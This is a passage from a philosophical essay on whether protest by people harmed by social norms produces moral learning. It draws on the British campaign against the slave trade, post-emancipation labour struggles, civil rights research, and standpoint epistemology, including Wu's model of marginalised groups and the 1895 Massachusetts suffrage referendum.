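Social movements are one place where people do this work together. Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, calls what movements do "engaged moral inquiry" and thinks philosophers should learn from it. On her account, a movement has to convince people that a situation is unjust and that a reasonable remedy exists and is achievable. Some members march, strike or sit in and bear the material burdens, while writers, historians, religious thinkers and artists produce social criticism, and leaders come to stand for the movement's values. Movements also find words, including names for injustices that had none. Participants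 who thought themselves powerless gain confidence that they can act politically.

Moody-Adams maintains that some of what movements discover applies beyond the society where they discovered it. Her main example is the idea that justice requires compassion for people's vulnerability to suffering as well as respect for them as persons. She thinks familiar moral theories have never adequately accounted for this combination.

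She writes chiefly about progressive movements, however, and calling a movement "progressive" already judges it. She argues that regressive movements often begin as a backlash against progressive ones and draw on panic and fear. This helps to judge a movement by its process only if one can recognise a backlash without first deciding who is right. One could check whether the protesters are losing power they held over other people, which can be done without judging their cause. White Southerners who wanted to keep segregation were losing such power, unlike the Black passengers who boycotted Montgomery's buses.

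### Compliance or insight

A critic could accept much of this and still say that disruption makes people comply without teaching them anything. A store owner who loses money to a boycott may start serving Black customers to get his income back, without changing what he thinks of them. Anderson herself describes something similar in the civil rights movement. She told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that when television showed the violence used to defend segregation, Northern businesses saw that it was bad for business and pressed the owners of Southern department stores to desegregate.

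People other than those who give in might also learn. Television viewers in the North had no store to lose, and Anderson says that they began to feel embarrassed by what they saw. The protesters may also understand the rule better after confronting it. And a store owner who desegregates for the money starts an experiment in living that he would never have chosen, and finds out what a desegregated store is like. If he had predicted that his white customers would leave or that fights would break out, he can now compare the prediction with what happens.

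According to Anderson, something like this happened after emancipation. Freed people's disputes over the terms of their work helped shape how their societies understood freedom, and partly corrected racist beliefs about them. The correction was only partial because people can misinterpret an experiment they live through, as the whites who called freed people lazy did.

These replies show how disruption could lead to insight, but we need historical evidence to know how often it has. Where it has not, Anderson has to concede the critic's point, because her process criterion depends on learning. A law that legislators passed only to end a disturbance may still be a great improvement, for example because it frees slaves, whatever the legislators think of them. But the way the law came about provides little evidence that it was an improvement, since legislators also give in to slaveholders who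 threaten to leave the union.

One sign of learning is that people keep to the new norm after the pressure ends. France failed that test under Napoleon. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because people can keep to a norm out of habit, or because the police enforce it, without understanding it. It would be more telling if the store owner began to take complaints seriously from a customer who had no boycott behind her.

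## Whether protest by the harmed changed moral opinion: abolition and civil rights

Anderson's main evidence that protest can change what people think, and not only what they do, is the British campaign against the slave trade. Her 2014 lecture on it began with John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became an Anglican priest and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious, but for years he had no scruples about buying and selling people. According to the University of Bath's account of the lecture, *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on the trade with horror only after abolitionists had seriously begun to challenge it. In 1788 he published a pamphlet repenting of his part in it and describing the cruelty he had seen on the ships.

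### The campaign against the slave trade, 1787–1807

Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and a mostly Quaker group founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787, and William Wilberforce took up the cause in Parliament. The Society linked local committees across the country, held public meetings, and printed poems, pamphlets and eyewitness testimony. Abolitionists also circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Clarkson said the diagram struck everyone who saw it with horror. Many people stopped buying slave-grown sugar.

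The petitions against the slave trade were unprecedented. Ryrie (2015), in *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, puts the number of signatures at about 1.5 million between 1787 and 1791, from a population of some twelve million. Other counts are much lower, but still several hundred thousand. More than 10,000 people signed in Manchester, a town that profited from the trade. In 1792 the House of Commons voted by 230 to 85 to end the trade, but the bill failed in the House of Lords. Parliament did not outlaw the trade until 1807.

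In a passage that Tam quotes, Anderson says that social movements inform the powerful and the wider public of needs that existing norms serve badly. They also show how committed the claimants are, and confront everyone else with experiences that stir their consciences. On her interpretation, Britons had thought little about slavery because they held power over slaves and benefited from it, and the petitions, boycotts and testimony made them think about it. She concludes from cases like this that moral progress comes largely from the political struggles of the oppressed.

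Money and fear do not easily explain the vote of 1807. Tam says the Act neither served the national economic interest nor helped manage a crisis. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, points out that the movement arose while the trade was at its height. The Act is therefore better evidence of a change of mind than a concession to a boycott would be. But hardly any of the petitioners had ever been slaves, so it is less clear that we can learn much from the campaign about protest by the people a norm harms.

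### A campaign by Britons, addressed to Britons

Tam bases her objection on this point. In Anderson's model, the people harmed by a norm must take part equally and directly in challenging it. Like the petitioners, the movement's founders and the families who gave up sugar were mostly white and free, while most of the slaves were thousands of miles away. Brown adds that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted. Nearly all the abolitionists expected freed people to keep working, and most Europeans on either side of the debate believed in some form of racial inferiority. Although these advocates could report that slaves suffered, the slaves could not correct what the advocates said on their behalf.

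Tam also argues that Britons had little to learn, because much of the public already thought slavery wrong. The trade's defenders in Britain, unlike slaveholders in America, seldom claimed that slaves were unfit for freedom. They avoided questions of justice and talked about the economy, as Anderson herself acknowledges. The movement may have given Newton the courage to speak rather than a new conviction, since on one disputed account he changed his mind before it began. Brown found that many people in the eighteenth century were horrified to learn about the slave trade but did nothing. He compares them to people today who know that meat involves cruelty and eat it anyway.

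But some of Tam's own evidence counts against her view. She quotes Robert Bisset, a Scottish writer who claimed in 1805 that even England's strongest opponents of tyranny had never doubted that slavery was just. If Bisset was right, those people did have something to learn. Ryrie similarly describes outright opposition to slavery as an eccentric position until late in the century.

Thinking of the slave trade as a necessary evil can also be a moral mistake. Someone who regrets the trade but believes that national prosperity justifies it sees that it does harm but not that it is wrong. This mistake is harder to attribute to power, since, as Ryrie notes, the profits went to relatively few people and most Britons got little from the trade beyond cheap sugar and tobacco.

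Tam thinks the real obstacle was a social norm. She follows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who holds that a group has a social norm when its members have jointly committed to a way of acting and everyone knows it. Conforming can be enough to commit them, even without spoken agreement. Each member then owes it to the others to conform. A mourner who would prefer to wear red feels she ought to wear black, and "that is what people here do" is a good explanation. Moral norms don't depend on acceptance in this way. Murder would still be wrong if everyone accepted it, and people outside a group can condemn a murder inside it.

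A social norm can therefore override a sincere moral conviction. Many parents in imperial China knew that binding their daughters' feet was cruel, but did it because their peers expected it of a good family. In Tam's view, supporting the slave trade was similarly part of being an honourable Briton before the 1770s, when national honour had a lot to do with commerce and property rights. The Quakers had long objected to slavery, but on religious grounds and mostly among themselves, which gave other Britons no reason to see the trade as dishonourable.

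According to Tam, people change a norm of this kind through "We"-reasoning, in which members of a group argue with one another about what their shared commitments require. An outsider harmed by the norm can call it immoral, but only a member has the standing to say that it betrays who "we" are.

The Quakers in the Society therefore wrote as Britons, and abolitionists called the planters "colonials", as if they were foreigners. Both sides claimed to defend British freedom. Defenders of the trade meant the freedom to trade and own property, while abolitionists meant freedom from another person's arbitrary power. Abolitionists could cite a 1772 case that Sharp had helped bring, in which Lord Mansfield ruled that a master could not force a fugitive slave out of England. The public took the ruling to mean that slavery was a colonial corruption of English law.

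Sharp also called slavery a national sin. This suited Britons, who had just lost their American colonies and, as Ryrie recounts, were asking what God was punishing them for. The Revolution 250 Podcast summarises a similar argument from Brown's book on abolition, that it was a way for Britons to restore their "moral capital".

If Tam is right, the British campaign supports a process criterion less than Anderson supposes. People can appeal to honour to defend whatever their group already takes pride in, and by Tam's own account honour had recently supported the slave trade. We would have to know that the trade was wrong before we could say that Britons had reinterpreted their honour for the better. But Tam does not offer "We"-reasoning as a complete method. She concedes that a group whose members are all ignorant or afraid cannot use it to correct itself, and may need to hear from the people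 it harms.

### Black abolitionists and slave revolts

A defender of Anderson could reply that this account understates the role of the people harmed by slavery. Slaves rebelled in the colonies and on slave ships, and their resistance won over some sailors and slaveholders who later became activists. In London, Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, another former slave, belonged to the Sons of Africa, a group of Black abolitionists. Their books helped refute the claim that Africans were naturally slavish.

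In 1783 Equiano told Sharp about the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had drowned 131 captives, hoping for an insurance payment. Ryrie says that publicity about the case confronted the British public with what slavery really meant, and the first petition to Parliament followed the same year. He also calls Philip Quaque, an African priest of the Church of England who worked at a trading post in what is now Ghana, a vital source of information for abolitionists.

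Tam answers that slaves have rebelled throughout history, so their rebellions can't explain why Britain changed in those particular twenty years. Black abolitionists were a small minority in the movement, which makes it hard to call their participation equal. They also did not try to speak as one group with other Britons. Cugoano identified himself as an African and demanded an end to slavery itself, while most of the movement asked only for an end to the slave trade.

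Tam's point about numbers shows that the campaign was not democratic in Anderson's sense. Her point about timing shows only that slave resistance, which was nothing new, can't explain why abolition happened when it did. Resistance could still have been necessary for abolition, as oxygen is for a fire. Tam comes close to saying this herself, since she thinks Mansfield would not have ruled as he did if resistance had not taught white people to see slaves as persons. He also had a case to decide only because a slave named James Somerset had run away. The British argument about national freedom therefore depended in part on an act of resistance by someone whom most Britons did not include in their "we".

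The revolt in Saint-Domingue, which The New York Review of Books calls the largest and most successful slave revolt in history, initially hurt the British abolition campaign. Ryrie says reports of atrocities there made abolitionism look dangerously naive. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, which studies past movements for lessons about helping animals, historians do not think the threat of uprisings did much to bring about the Act of 1807. Opponents of abolition invoked that threat far more often than supporters did.

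Revolts may have had more influence on the later decision to free the slaves in British colonies. Animal Charity Evaluators says that a failed uprising in Demerara, in present-day Guyana, eventually made British attitudes more favourable to emancipation. The Nation's *Of Human Bondage* says that West Indian planters accepted emancipation partly because they remembered Haiti, though they also received compensation and kept their land. Their acceptance, given out of fear and on good terms, is hardly evidence that they had learned slavery was wrong.

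### Many revolts, one lasting movement

Resistance by enslaved people does not seem to have been enough to convince societies that slavery is wrong. Brown told 80,000 Hours that enslaved people had always done whatever they could to escape slavery, alone and together, and that their revolts rightly count as antislavery. But he knows of no movement before the eighteenth century that aimed to abolish slavery everywhere. Earlier critics attacked particular practices. In sixteenth-century Spain, for example, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Crown's right to enslave Native Americans, and the debate led to limits on coercion.

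Terror was one reason resistance so rarely succeeded. A slave in the Americas who disobeyed could lose an ear or an arm, so Brown finds it extraordinary that there were any rebellions at all. The lack of abolitionist movements doesn't show that people had nothing to learn from resistance, partly because slaveholders could usually suppress it before they had to consider what it meant.

In Brown's account, the American Revolution divided the people who benefited from slavery. While the empire was united, almost everyone with political influence had a reason to keep quiet about it. Once the quarrel began, American patriots blamed British slave merchants, and the British blamed American planters. Antislavery became useful to people with very different aims. Brown thinks everyone in the movement, except perhaps the Quaker Anthony Benezet, had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as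 much. Clarkson, for example, was still in his twenties and hoped to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think these other purposes made people insincere.

He also gives argument some credit. An old justification for slavery held that captives taken in a just war had been spared death and could therefore be enslaved. In the mid-eighteenth century, critics came to treat this as a convenient fiction.

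Brown thinks the abolition of slavery was very unlikely, although he accepts that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. He goes too far when he says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Vermont's 1777 constitution outlawed slavery, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue won their freedom in a revolt that Britain tried to put down. Still, British diplomatic and naval pressure did much to end other countries' slave trades. The worldwide consensus against slavery therefore did not come from many countries independently reaching the same conclusion. To the extent that governments adopted the norm under British pressure, their agreement is weaker evidence that it was right.

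This history shows that people harmed by a norm may protest for centuries without changing the opinion of those who benefit from it, and that whether anyone listens can depend on a dispute that has nothing to do with the protesters. It doesn't refute Anderson, who never claimed that resistance always succeeds.

### What freed people took freedom to mean

Anderson has better evidence from the period after abolition, when the people slavery had harmed took part directly. Governments in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to decide what form free labour would take. According to King's College London's *The apprenticeship system*, the British minister who introduced the abolition bill called it a "mighty experiment". But officials and planters mainly wanted to find out whether free people would keep the plantations running, while freed people often wanted to stop working on plantations altogether.

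Nearly all of Haiti's early rulers, including the former slave Toussaint Louverture, thought the country needed some version of the plantation system. Ordinary Haitians fled to the mountains or burned the cane fields they left behind. Reason's *Seeing Like an Anarchist* reports that they mostly won. The government stopped trying to restrict free movement and slowly began to recognise some of their informal land claims. Toussaint's example suggests that people who have suffered under a system can still impose a similar one after gaining power, as Anderson's account of moral bias would lead us to expect.

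Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 took effect in Jamaica in August 1834. It made former slaves "apprentices", who had to keep working without pay for their old masters for most of the week. The British government hoped this would ease the transition and keep the sugar estates supplied with labour. Magistrates took over the power to punish workers. Griffith Hughes (2003) concludes that planters responded with coercion, which drove their workers from the plantations. Apprenticeship ended in 1838, two years earlier than planned for field workers.

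British abolitionists often said they hoped freed people would become "peasants", but *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) explains that they did not mean smallholders or tenant farmers. Freed people who left to farm their own plots were therefore rejecting their supporters' idea of freedom as well as their former masters'.

Many freed people in the United States also thought that freedom required land. Svabek shows that they valued land for privacy, self-reliance and the chance to build communities. Most did not get land. According to the Searchable Museum's *Visions of Freedom*, white employers generally kept wages as low as possible and used intimidation and fraud to control Black workers. Many families became sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields in return for part of the crop, and thousands of people left the South.

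Anderson's claim that freed people's participation widened their freedom is most convincing for Haiti and Jamaica, where the systems officials designed broke down because workers refused to live by them. In the United States, freed people's resistance showed what they wanted, but landowners had enough power to deny it to most of them.

It is also hard to find out how well the new arrangements worked for the people who chose them. History in Focus notes that once freed people moved off the plantations, they largely vanished from the statistics, so there are no records of their death rates or incomes. A historian who relied on sugar production figures might call the experiment a failure, but those figures would show only that the estates had lost workers, not whether the workers were better off.

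The experiments changed what freedom meant in practice, at least in Haiti and Jamaica. There is less evidence that they changed the opinions of people who had benefited from slavery. For example, a planter whose workers had left could go on believing they were lazy.

### Measuring the effect of civil rights protest

Opinion data and election results make the American civil rights movement easier to study. Anderson argues that disruption and televised violence convinced white people that segregation was unacceptable. Tam takes an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that suggests another explanation. Some restaurant and hotel owners in the segregated South could have made more money by serving everyone, but they turned Black customers away because other white people expected it and would otherwise have thought them disloyal or greedy. Some of these owners later lobbied for the Civil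 Rights Act of 1964, which required their competitors to serve Black customers too.

Protest and the law could get owners like these to desegregate without changing any moral belief, just by removing the penalty for doing what the owners already preferred. We can't tell from the lobbying how common such owners were, because a businessman who expected to have to desegregate anyway had good reason to want his competitors to do the same.

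Researchers can measure the effect of protest on white opinion more generally by comparing attitudes or votes in counties that had protests with those in counties that did not. But organisers needed local supporters, and they sometimes chose a city because they expected its police to react violently in front of the cameras, so white residents of those places may already have differed from whites elsewhere. Rainfall offers a partial solution because it keeps people off the streets and does not depend on local opinion. If counties where it rained on the day of a planned protest later voted differently from counties where it stayed dry, the protests may be the reason.

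Even a sound comparison of counties would miss part of the effect, because people far from the protests saw them on television. Votes are also an imperfect measure of moral opinion. A white voter might have supported a candidate who favoured civil rights because she had come to think segregation unjust, or because she hoped concessions would end the marches. Another might have believed segregation was wrong but switched to a law-and-order candidate because he feared riots. Survey questions about whether segregation is just can separate these motives better than election results, if people answer honestly.

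### When a complaint stops people listening

Protest can also harden the opinions it is supposed to change. Anderson (2022), in *Can We Talk?*, distinguishes claims about what people ought to do, such as preventing a harm, from judgements about how good or bad someone is. When people feel blamed or shamed, they tend to hear a claim about what they ought to do as a judgement of themselves, so they defend their own standing and ignore the problem. She accepts that shaming is sometimes justified, but thinks it often provokes resentment, especially when thousands of people join in against one person online.

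Her example from Marathon County, Wisconsin, shows that even a mild, polite request can provoke a backlash. In 2021 the county board met to consider a resolution declaring the county "a community for all". Black and Hmong residents had asked for it, without blocking roads or boycotting shops. Some of them had been unable to rent a flat until a white person vouched for them. White opponents denied that there was any discrimination, and said that raising the subject was divisive and amounted to calling them racists.

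Anderson suggests gentler methods, and one of them has experimental support. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers to voters' homes in Florida to talk about a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The canvassers asked voters whether anyone had ever judged them negatively for being different, listened without criticism, and described similar experiences of their own or of a transgender friend. They then encouraged voters to consider how being judged might help them understand what transgender people feel. They did not argue for the law. Voters who had these conversations were more likely to support the law than voters in a control group, and the effect lasted. A later experiment on immigration policy had similar results.

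This is evidence against the view that people change their minds only when protesters make it impossible to carry on as before. Nobody disrupted these voters' lives, and they were free to shut the door. But they did hear about the experiences of people harmed by discrimination, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have learned as much otherwise.

Anderson can consistently recommend both approaches if they are for different people. A sheriff who can ignore every complaint may need pressure before he will listen, whereas an ordinary voter may need to feel that nobody is attacking her. But both see the same protest. A sit-in that gets a store owner to negotiate might also convince some of his customers that the protesters despise them.

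The burden of patient conversation also often falls on the people who have been harmed. Anderson describes Ayaz Virji, a Muslim doctor in a small Minnesota town whose neighbours became hostile during the 2016 election. He gave public talks about his faith and his family, and won over some of his neighbours. She says it would be unjust to expect every member of a marginalised group to do the same.

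Broockman and Kalla's control group gives good reason to think that the conversations caused the change in opinion, but not that the new opinion was better than the old one. Opponents of the law could train canvassers to listen just as patiently, and might move voters just as far in the other direction. Similarly, a study of protest could find that white crowds outside newly integrated schools had increased support for segregation. Knowing how many people changed their minds isn't enough to call either change progress. We would also have to know what they had come to understand about the lives of those the norm affects, and whether it was true.

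## What affected people are placed to know

If judging a change in a norm requires true beliefs about the lives it affects, the people living those lives are the obvious ones to ask. How much their answers are worth depends on what they have learned from their position, because people can live under a norm for decades and still take it for granted, or blame themselves for the harm it does them.

### Position, experience and standpoint

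In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole (2023) imagines a designer hired to make a city block accessible to disabled people. The designer has professional training, but a wheelchair user may know more about which kerbs and doors will cause trouble.

Belonging to the group doesn't guarantee this knowledge. A woman who started using a wheelchair yesterday belongs to it, but she may not have had to get over a kerb yet. She has an interest at stake, but so does the shopkeeper who would have to pay for a ramp. After ten years she will have plenty of lived experience, but she could still see her trouble with kerbs as a private misfortune. She would then lack a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of a social arrangement, worked out from the position of those it disadvantages. Disabled activists in Britain reached such an understanding in the 1970s, when they argued that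 the way society organised its buildings and jobs disabled them, on top of their physical impairments. Many people had struggled with steps for years without reaching that conclusion.

Standpoint theory began with Marx's claim that workers could understand capitalism in ways their employers could not. Nancy Hartsock extended this to women in 1983. The theory has two main theses:

- The situated knowledge thesis holds that people's social position, including their identity and material conditions, influences what they experience, and so shapes and limits what they know.
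- The epistemic privilege thesis holds that social disadvantage can give people an advantage in knowing, above all in understanding the arrangement that disadvantages them.

According to Toole, one person is better placed than another to answer a question if they have more evidence about it or reason better from the evidence they have. For example, if two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and one has drunk too much wine, the sober one is better placed to work out the shares.

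Neither thesis implies that disadvantaged people are always right. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, says that standpoint theorists reject the idea that such people automatically know better. One problem is that the idea can't explain why some disadvantaged people sincerely accept the ideology that justifies their treatment.

This is why many theorists call a standpoint an achievement. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello 2025) retells the story of Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University who had experience without a standpoint. A senior scientist kept brushing against her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. She took the stairs to avoid him, developed chronic pains, asked for a transfer and then resigned. When an official asked why she had left, she was too ashamed to describe what he had done and gave personal reasons, so she got no unemployment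 benefit. The women who took up her case in 1975 found that they all had similar stories, and they settled on the name "sexual harassment".

### Exposure, and watching the powerful

The simplest reason to expect disadvantaged people to know more is that the harm happens to them, so they see it more often than others do and have more reason to pay attention. Toole adds that repeated experience trains attention, so that someone who has often met one form of sexism tends to notice the next. But exposure is better evidence of a harm than of its cause. A tenant knows that her flat is damp, but may need a surveyor to tell her whether the cause is the roof or the drains.

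Disadvantaged people also have to study those with power over them. W. E. B. Du Bois called the result double consciousness, which means seeing the world both from their own position and as the dominant group sees it. James Baldwin wrote that he had spent most of his life "watching white people and outwitting them" to survive. Black domestic workers in white American homes learned a great deal about their employers, who hardly noticed them and had much less need to study them. In Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*, a maid uses such knowledge to solve a series of murders.

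Living under the power of others gives people practical knowledge, mainly of what the powerful are likely to do. A slave had to read his master's moods, but had little chance to learn about the Liverpool merchants who gave the master credit. People can also predict a demand without seeing that it is unjust. A maid could know exactly how her employer liked to be obeyed and still think obedience was her duty.

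### From a complaint to a claim

In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, Haslanger (2021) borrows the phrase "good subjects" from the French Marxist Louis Althusser, who used it for people who have learned the rules of an arrangement so well that nobody has to force them to comply. A group of good subjects could describe in detail how their household or workplace runs without seeing anything wrong with it. So she thinks including people from many backgrounds in an inquiry is important but won't be enough to produce criticism.

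Her remedy is consciousness-raising, in which people compare their experiences in a group and look for a common explanation. It often starts with a refusal that the person can't yet justify. At that stage the refusal may be only what she calls a whine, a dislike that gives nobody else a reason to act, like a child's objection to bedtime. The person then has to find out whether the problem is their own conduct, one badly behaved individual, or a practice that treats everyone in their position this way. This is hard to settle alone, especially if shame has kept the others quiet.

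The group next proposes an explanation, checks it against outside evidence, including social science, and revises it if necessary. It makes a moral claim on other people only after that. Haslanger says these steps need not come in a fixed order. She also wants members to guard against bias among themselves, since some will have more power than others.

Groups often have to invent words for their shared experiences. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists who began meeting in Boston in 1974, found that other people had considered all of them both clever and ugly. They called this "smart-ugly", and the term helped them see how developing their minds had harmed their social lives. Toole gives the example of colourism, prejudice in favour of lighter skin. Someone who has the concept is more likely to notice which Black actresses appear on magazine covers. She compares this to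 medical training, which may let a doctor see high blood pressure in a list of symptoms that a patient takes for a panic attack.

The comparison also explains how outsiders can learn. In 2019, girls at a high school in Bethesda, Maryland, found that boys had ranked them by their looks, with scores from 5.5 to 9.4. The school gave one boy detention. The next day forty girls protested at the main office. The school then held a two-and-a-half-hour meeting, where several of the girls described earlier harassment and abuse. The boy responsible for the list said afterwards that it had been easy to lose sight of the consequences. The girls' contention made their understanding public, and at least one person who had not shared their experience seems to have learned from it.

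But a group can go through something very like consciousness-raising and end up badly wrong. Haslanger's examples are opponents of vaccination and neo-Nazis, who also compare grievances and come to see the world differently. Toole's claim that consciousness-raising is sufficient for privileged knowledge can be true only if the term excludes such failures. Haslanger relies on the outside check to tell the failures from the successes. Researchers can test vaccine opponents' claims about children's health, and other people need not honour a demand that rests on a refuted claim.

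This works less well where the dispute is about values, or where social scientists have not yet taken up the group's concepts. She accepts that some misguided claims may be impossible to refute with evidence, and that her account is incomplete until she says what objectivity requires. Even a successful group establishes only a pro tanto claim, which other considerations may outweigh.

### A model of a group that others ignore

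Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, describes another way disadvantaged people can end up better informed, which requires neither suffering nor shared analysis. They need only keep listening to the dominant group while it ignores what they say.

In Wu's computer model, people choose repeatedly between two options. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds more often, say 60% of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 60% or 40%. Each person begins with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who are more than 50% confident try B, the others choose A, and everyone shares the results. Because they already know A's rate, they learn only from trials of B.

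They revise their confidence by Bayes' rule. Someone who is 70% confident in B and sees it succeed once moves to

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78.

One failure would have taken them down to about 61%. Three in a row would take them to 41%, and they would stop trying B.

Wu then divides the population in two. Members of the marginalised group learn from everyone's results, while members of the dominant group learn only from one another's. The assumption is that people without power can't safely ignore those who have it. The groups are otherwise the same.

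Wu ran the model 10,000 times at each combination of settings, with between 3 and 18 people. The marginalised group was more likely than the dominant group to discover that B was better, and it did so sooner. One reason is that its members had more information. But except when the problem was very easy, they also discovered the truth more often than people in a community where everyone listened to everyone, even though those people had just as much information.

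This happens because the first few trials of B may fail through bad luck. A community that shares all its results may then abandon B at once and never find out that it was better. A dominant group that ignores some of the bad results keeps trying B for longer, and the marginalised group sees the later results and can come to favour B again.

The community as a whole still learns the truth less often and more slowly when the dominant group ignores the marginalised group's reports than when everybody listens. Some runs end in a permanent split, in which the marginalised group knows that B is better and keeps reporting it, while the dominant group stays with A.

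Wu also tried versions in which people mostly had contacts within their own group. The marginalised group still discovered the truth more often, even when its members had fewer sources of information than the dominant group, but it was often slower. In another version, the dominant group discounted the marginalised group's reports but didn't ignore them completely. Both groups then reached the truth equally often, but the marginalised group reached it first.

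The advantage depends on access to the other group's results. If the marginalised group shared its results but could no longer see the dominant group's, the dominant group would have the advantage. Wu uses much the same model for industrial scientists who read academic research and keep their own findings secret, though these scientists are not oppressed. The powerful have often restricted access, as when several Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read.

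Wu and Zollman, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discuss how to tell when a network model applies to a real social system. For moral disagreements, the model's most doubtful assumption is that option B is better for everyone. A planter and a slave could have agreed about every consequence of slavery and still disagreed about which option was better. The model makes it plausible that the people nobody listens to will get more of the facts right, but it doesn't represent a dispute about whose interests those facts should be used to serve.

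### Whether oppression itself adds anything

The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, since they meet it more often and have more reason to care. But Dror denies that being oppressed gives them a way of knowing about it that nobody else could have. Dror thinks nearly all of their advantage comes from exposure, motivation, shared analysis and listening to both sides, which a privileged person could in principle have too.

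Dror's main example, as Vanello recounts it, is Jane, a white woman who knows every fact about the oppression of Black people in the United States, including the moral facts. She doesn't know what it feels like to face racial discrimination as a Black woman, because she has never experienced it. According to Dror, she still understands how American racism works as well as anyone. Oppression is wrong mostly because of how people are treated, for example that they are less free than others, and Jane can know about that without having felt it.

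Dror makes one exception, for claims about oppression that are true partly because of how people feel. Someone who had a particular experience is better placed than others to know that it hurt.

Vanello replies that feeling and wrong are harder to separate than this suggests. In his view, the harassment of Carmita Wood was wrong partly because she had to rebuild her sense of self around having been harassed. Someone who has gone through this can work out from her own case what is wrong with harassment in general, in a way a bystander can't. He doesn't claim that victims know more overall, and he accepts that others can learn much of what is wrong with harassment from them. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, also ask whether oppressed people's emotions give them an advantage.

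Dror seems right that most knowledge of how an unjust arrangement works can pass from one person to another. Otherwise there would be little point in victims telling anyone about it. But Jane has all her knowledge by stipulation. A real Jane would have had to get much of it from Black people who had faced discrimination, directly or through books that relied on them. The example shows that outsiders can come to share this knowledge, but not that they could have gathered it by themselves. The exception also applies to many disputes about norms, because these are often about whether a norm hurts anyone and how badly.

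Dror concludes that if privileged people can find out about oppression, they are often to blame for not knowing about it. Many standpoint theorists would welcome this practical conclusion.

### The Massachusetts vote of 1895

This leaves open how to interpret affected people who say they are content, or say nothing. A preference is adaptive when a lack of options has shaped it, so that a person endorses an arrangement that harms them. The usual illustration is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If disadvantaged people often have such preferences, asking them about a norm may reveal only how well they have adjusted to it.

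In November 1895, Massachusetts held an advisory referendum on whether to let women vote in city and town elections. Unusually, women could vote in the referendum themselves. The state had let them vote for school committees since 1879, and any woman qualified to do so could register. About 600,000 women qualified, of whom some 43,000 registered and 23,000 voted.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 22,204 | 86,970 |
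| Voted no | 861 | 186,976 |
| Share of votes in favour | 96% | 32% |
| Approximate turnout among those eligible | 4% | 50% |

Opponents of suffrage concluded that women did not want the vote. They pointed out, correctly, that more than nine in ten women had stayed away from the polls and that in dozens of towns no woman had voted yes. Suffragists replied, also correctly, that the women who did vote were overwhelmingly in favour and that in most towns not one had voted no.

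The difference in turnout is weaker evidence of women's views than it seems. Men were already at the polls to elect a governor, whereas women had to register in advance and make the trip to answer a single question, and the legislature was free to ignore the result. Many suffragists called the vote a sham. Anti-suffrage campaigners had also advised women to stay at home, so a woman who didn't vote may have been following their advice, or she may have been indifferent, busy, or afraid of her husband's reaction. The 96% is also a poor guide to the views of the women who stayed away, because those who took the trouble to vote were probably the keenest.

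A third reading is that many of the absent women had adapted to a society that treated politics as men's business, and may have stopped wanting what they did not expect to get. One test is what people want once they have the option. Women in Wyoming had voted since 1870, and women in Colorado had gained the vote in 1893, and neither group organised in any numbers to give it up. After women won the vote nationally in 1920, far fewer women than men voted at first. The gap closed over the following decades, and since 1980 women have voted at higher rates than men in every presidential election. This pattern fits the idea that lack of opportunity had dampened women's desire to vote, but it also fits the idea that people come to want whatever their society expects of them, both before and after a reform.

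The charge of adaptation is also easy to abuse, since anyone can make it against women who disagree with them. It fits the leaders of the women's campaign against suffrage poorly. Many were wealthy, well-connected Bostonians who wrote pamphlets, organised petitions and lobbied legislators, so they had not given up on politics. They already had influence through their families and charities, and may have expected to lose some of it if every woman had a vote. If so, they were protecting an advantage. The charge is more plausible for a mill worker who had never thought about the question, but nobody asked such women why they stayed at home.

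It would be fairer to ask whether women on both sides knew of an alternative, could discuss it without fear of punishment, and had compared their experiences with those of other women. Suffragists had been comparing experiences for decades, so their votes carried more information than a count of 22,204 alone, though even they knew more about the lives of women like themselves than about the mill worker's.

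### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticises a common way of acting on standpoint theory in universities and activist groups. A privileged person who has learned that marginalised people know more will "pass the mic", or defer to whichever member of a marginalised group is present. The Jacobin interview *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) summarises his objections that the practice caricatures marginalised people, gives the most power to the elite among them, and weakens relationships between people who are trying to do something together.

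His point about elites is that the people in a seminar room or on a committee got there through schools, jobs and contacts that most members of their group never had. A Black professor may know a great deal about racism in universities but no more than his white colleagues about life in a prison. If they defer to him about prisons because he is Black, they may feel they have listened to the people most affected, even though those people are not in the room. The Boston women who told legislators what women wanted were in a similar position. The Combahee River Collective formed partly because white women led the feminist movement and men led the Black one, and neither movement had given Black women the means to understand their own situation.

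Group membership can still be useful evidence when an inquirer knows nothing else relevant. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* notes that it can stand in for sources of knowledge that the inquirer can't observe. Someone who knows only that one stranger is disabled and another isn't has reason to ask the disabled one about the city block. But the inquirer can usually find out more, such as how long each has lived there and how they get around, and each such fact makes membership less informative. Anyone recruiting affected people to a panel would need to ask about these things too.

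Deference also lets listeners avoid checking what they are told. Táíwò denies that suffering reliably educates people. Oppression, in the words of the interview's title, is "not a prep school". Someone may learn a great deal from pain, or it may only leave them exhausted or suspicious of the wrong people. He would rather have people build institutions and relationships that let them find things out together.

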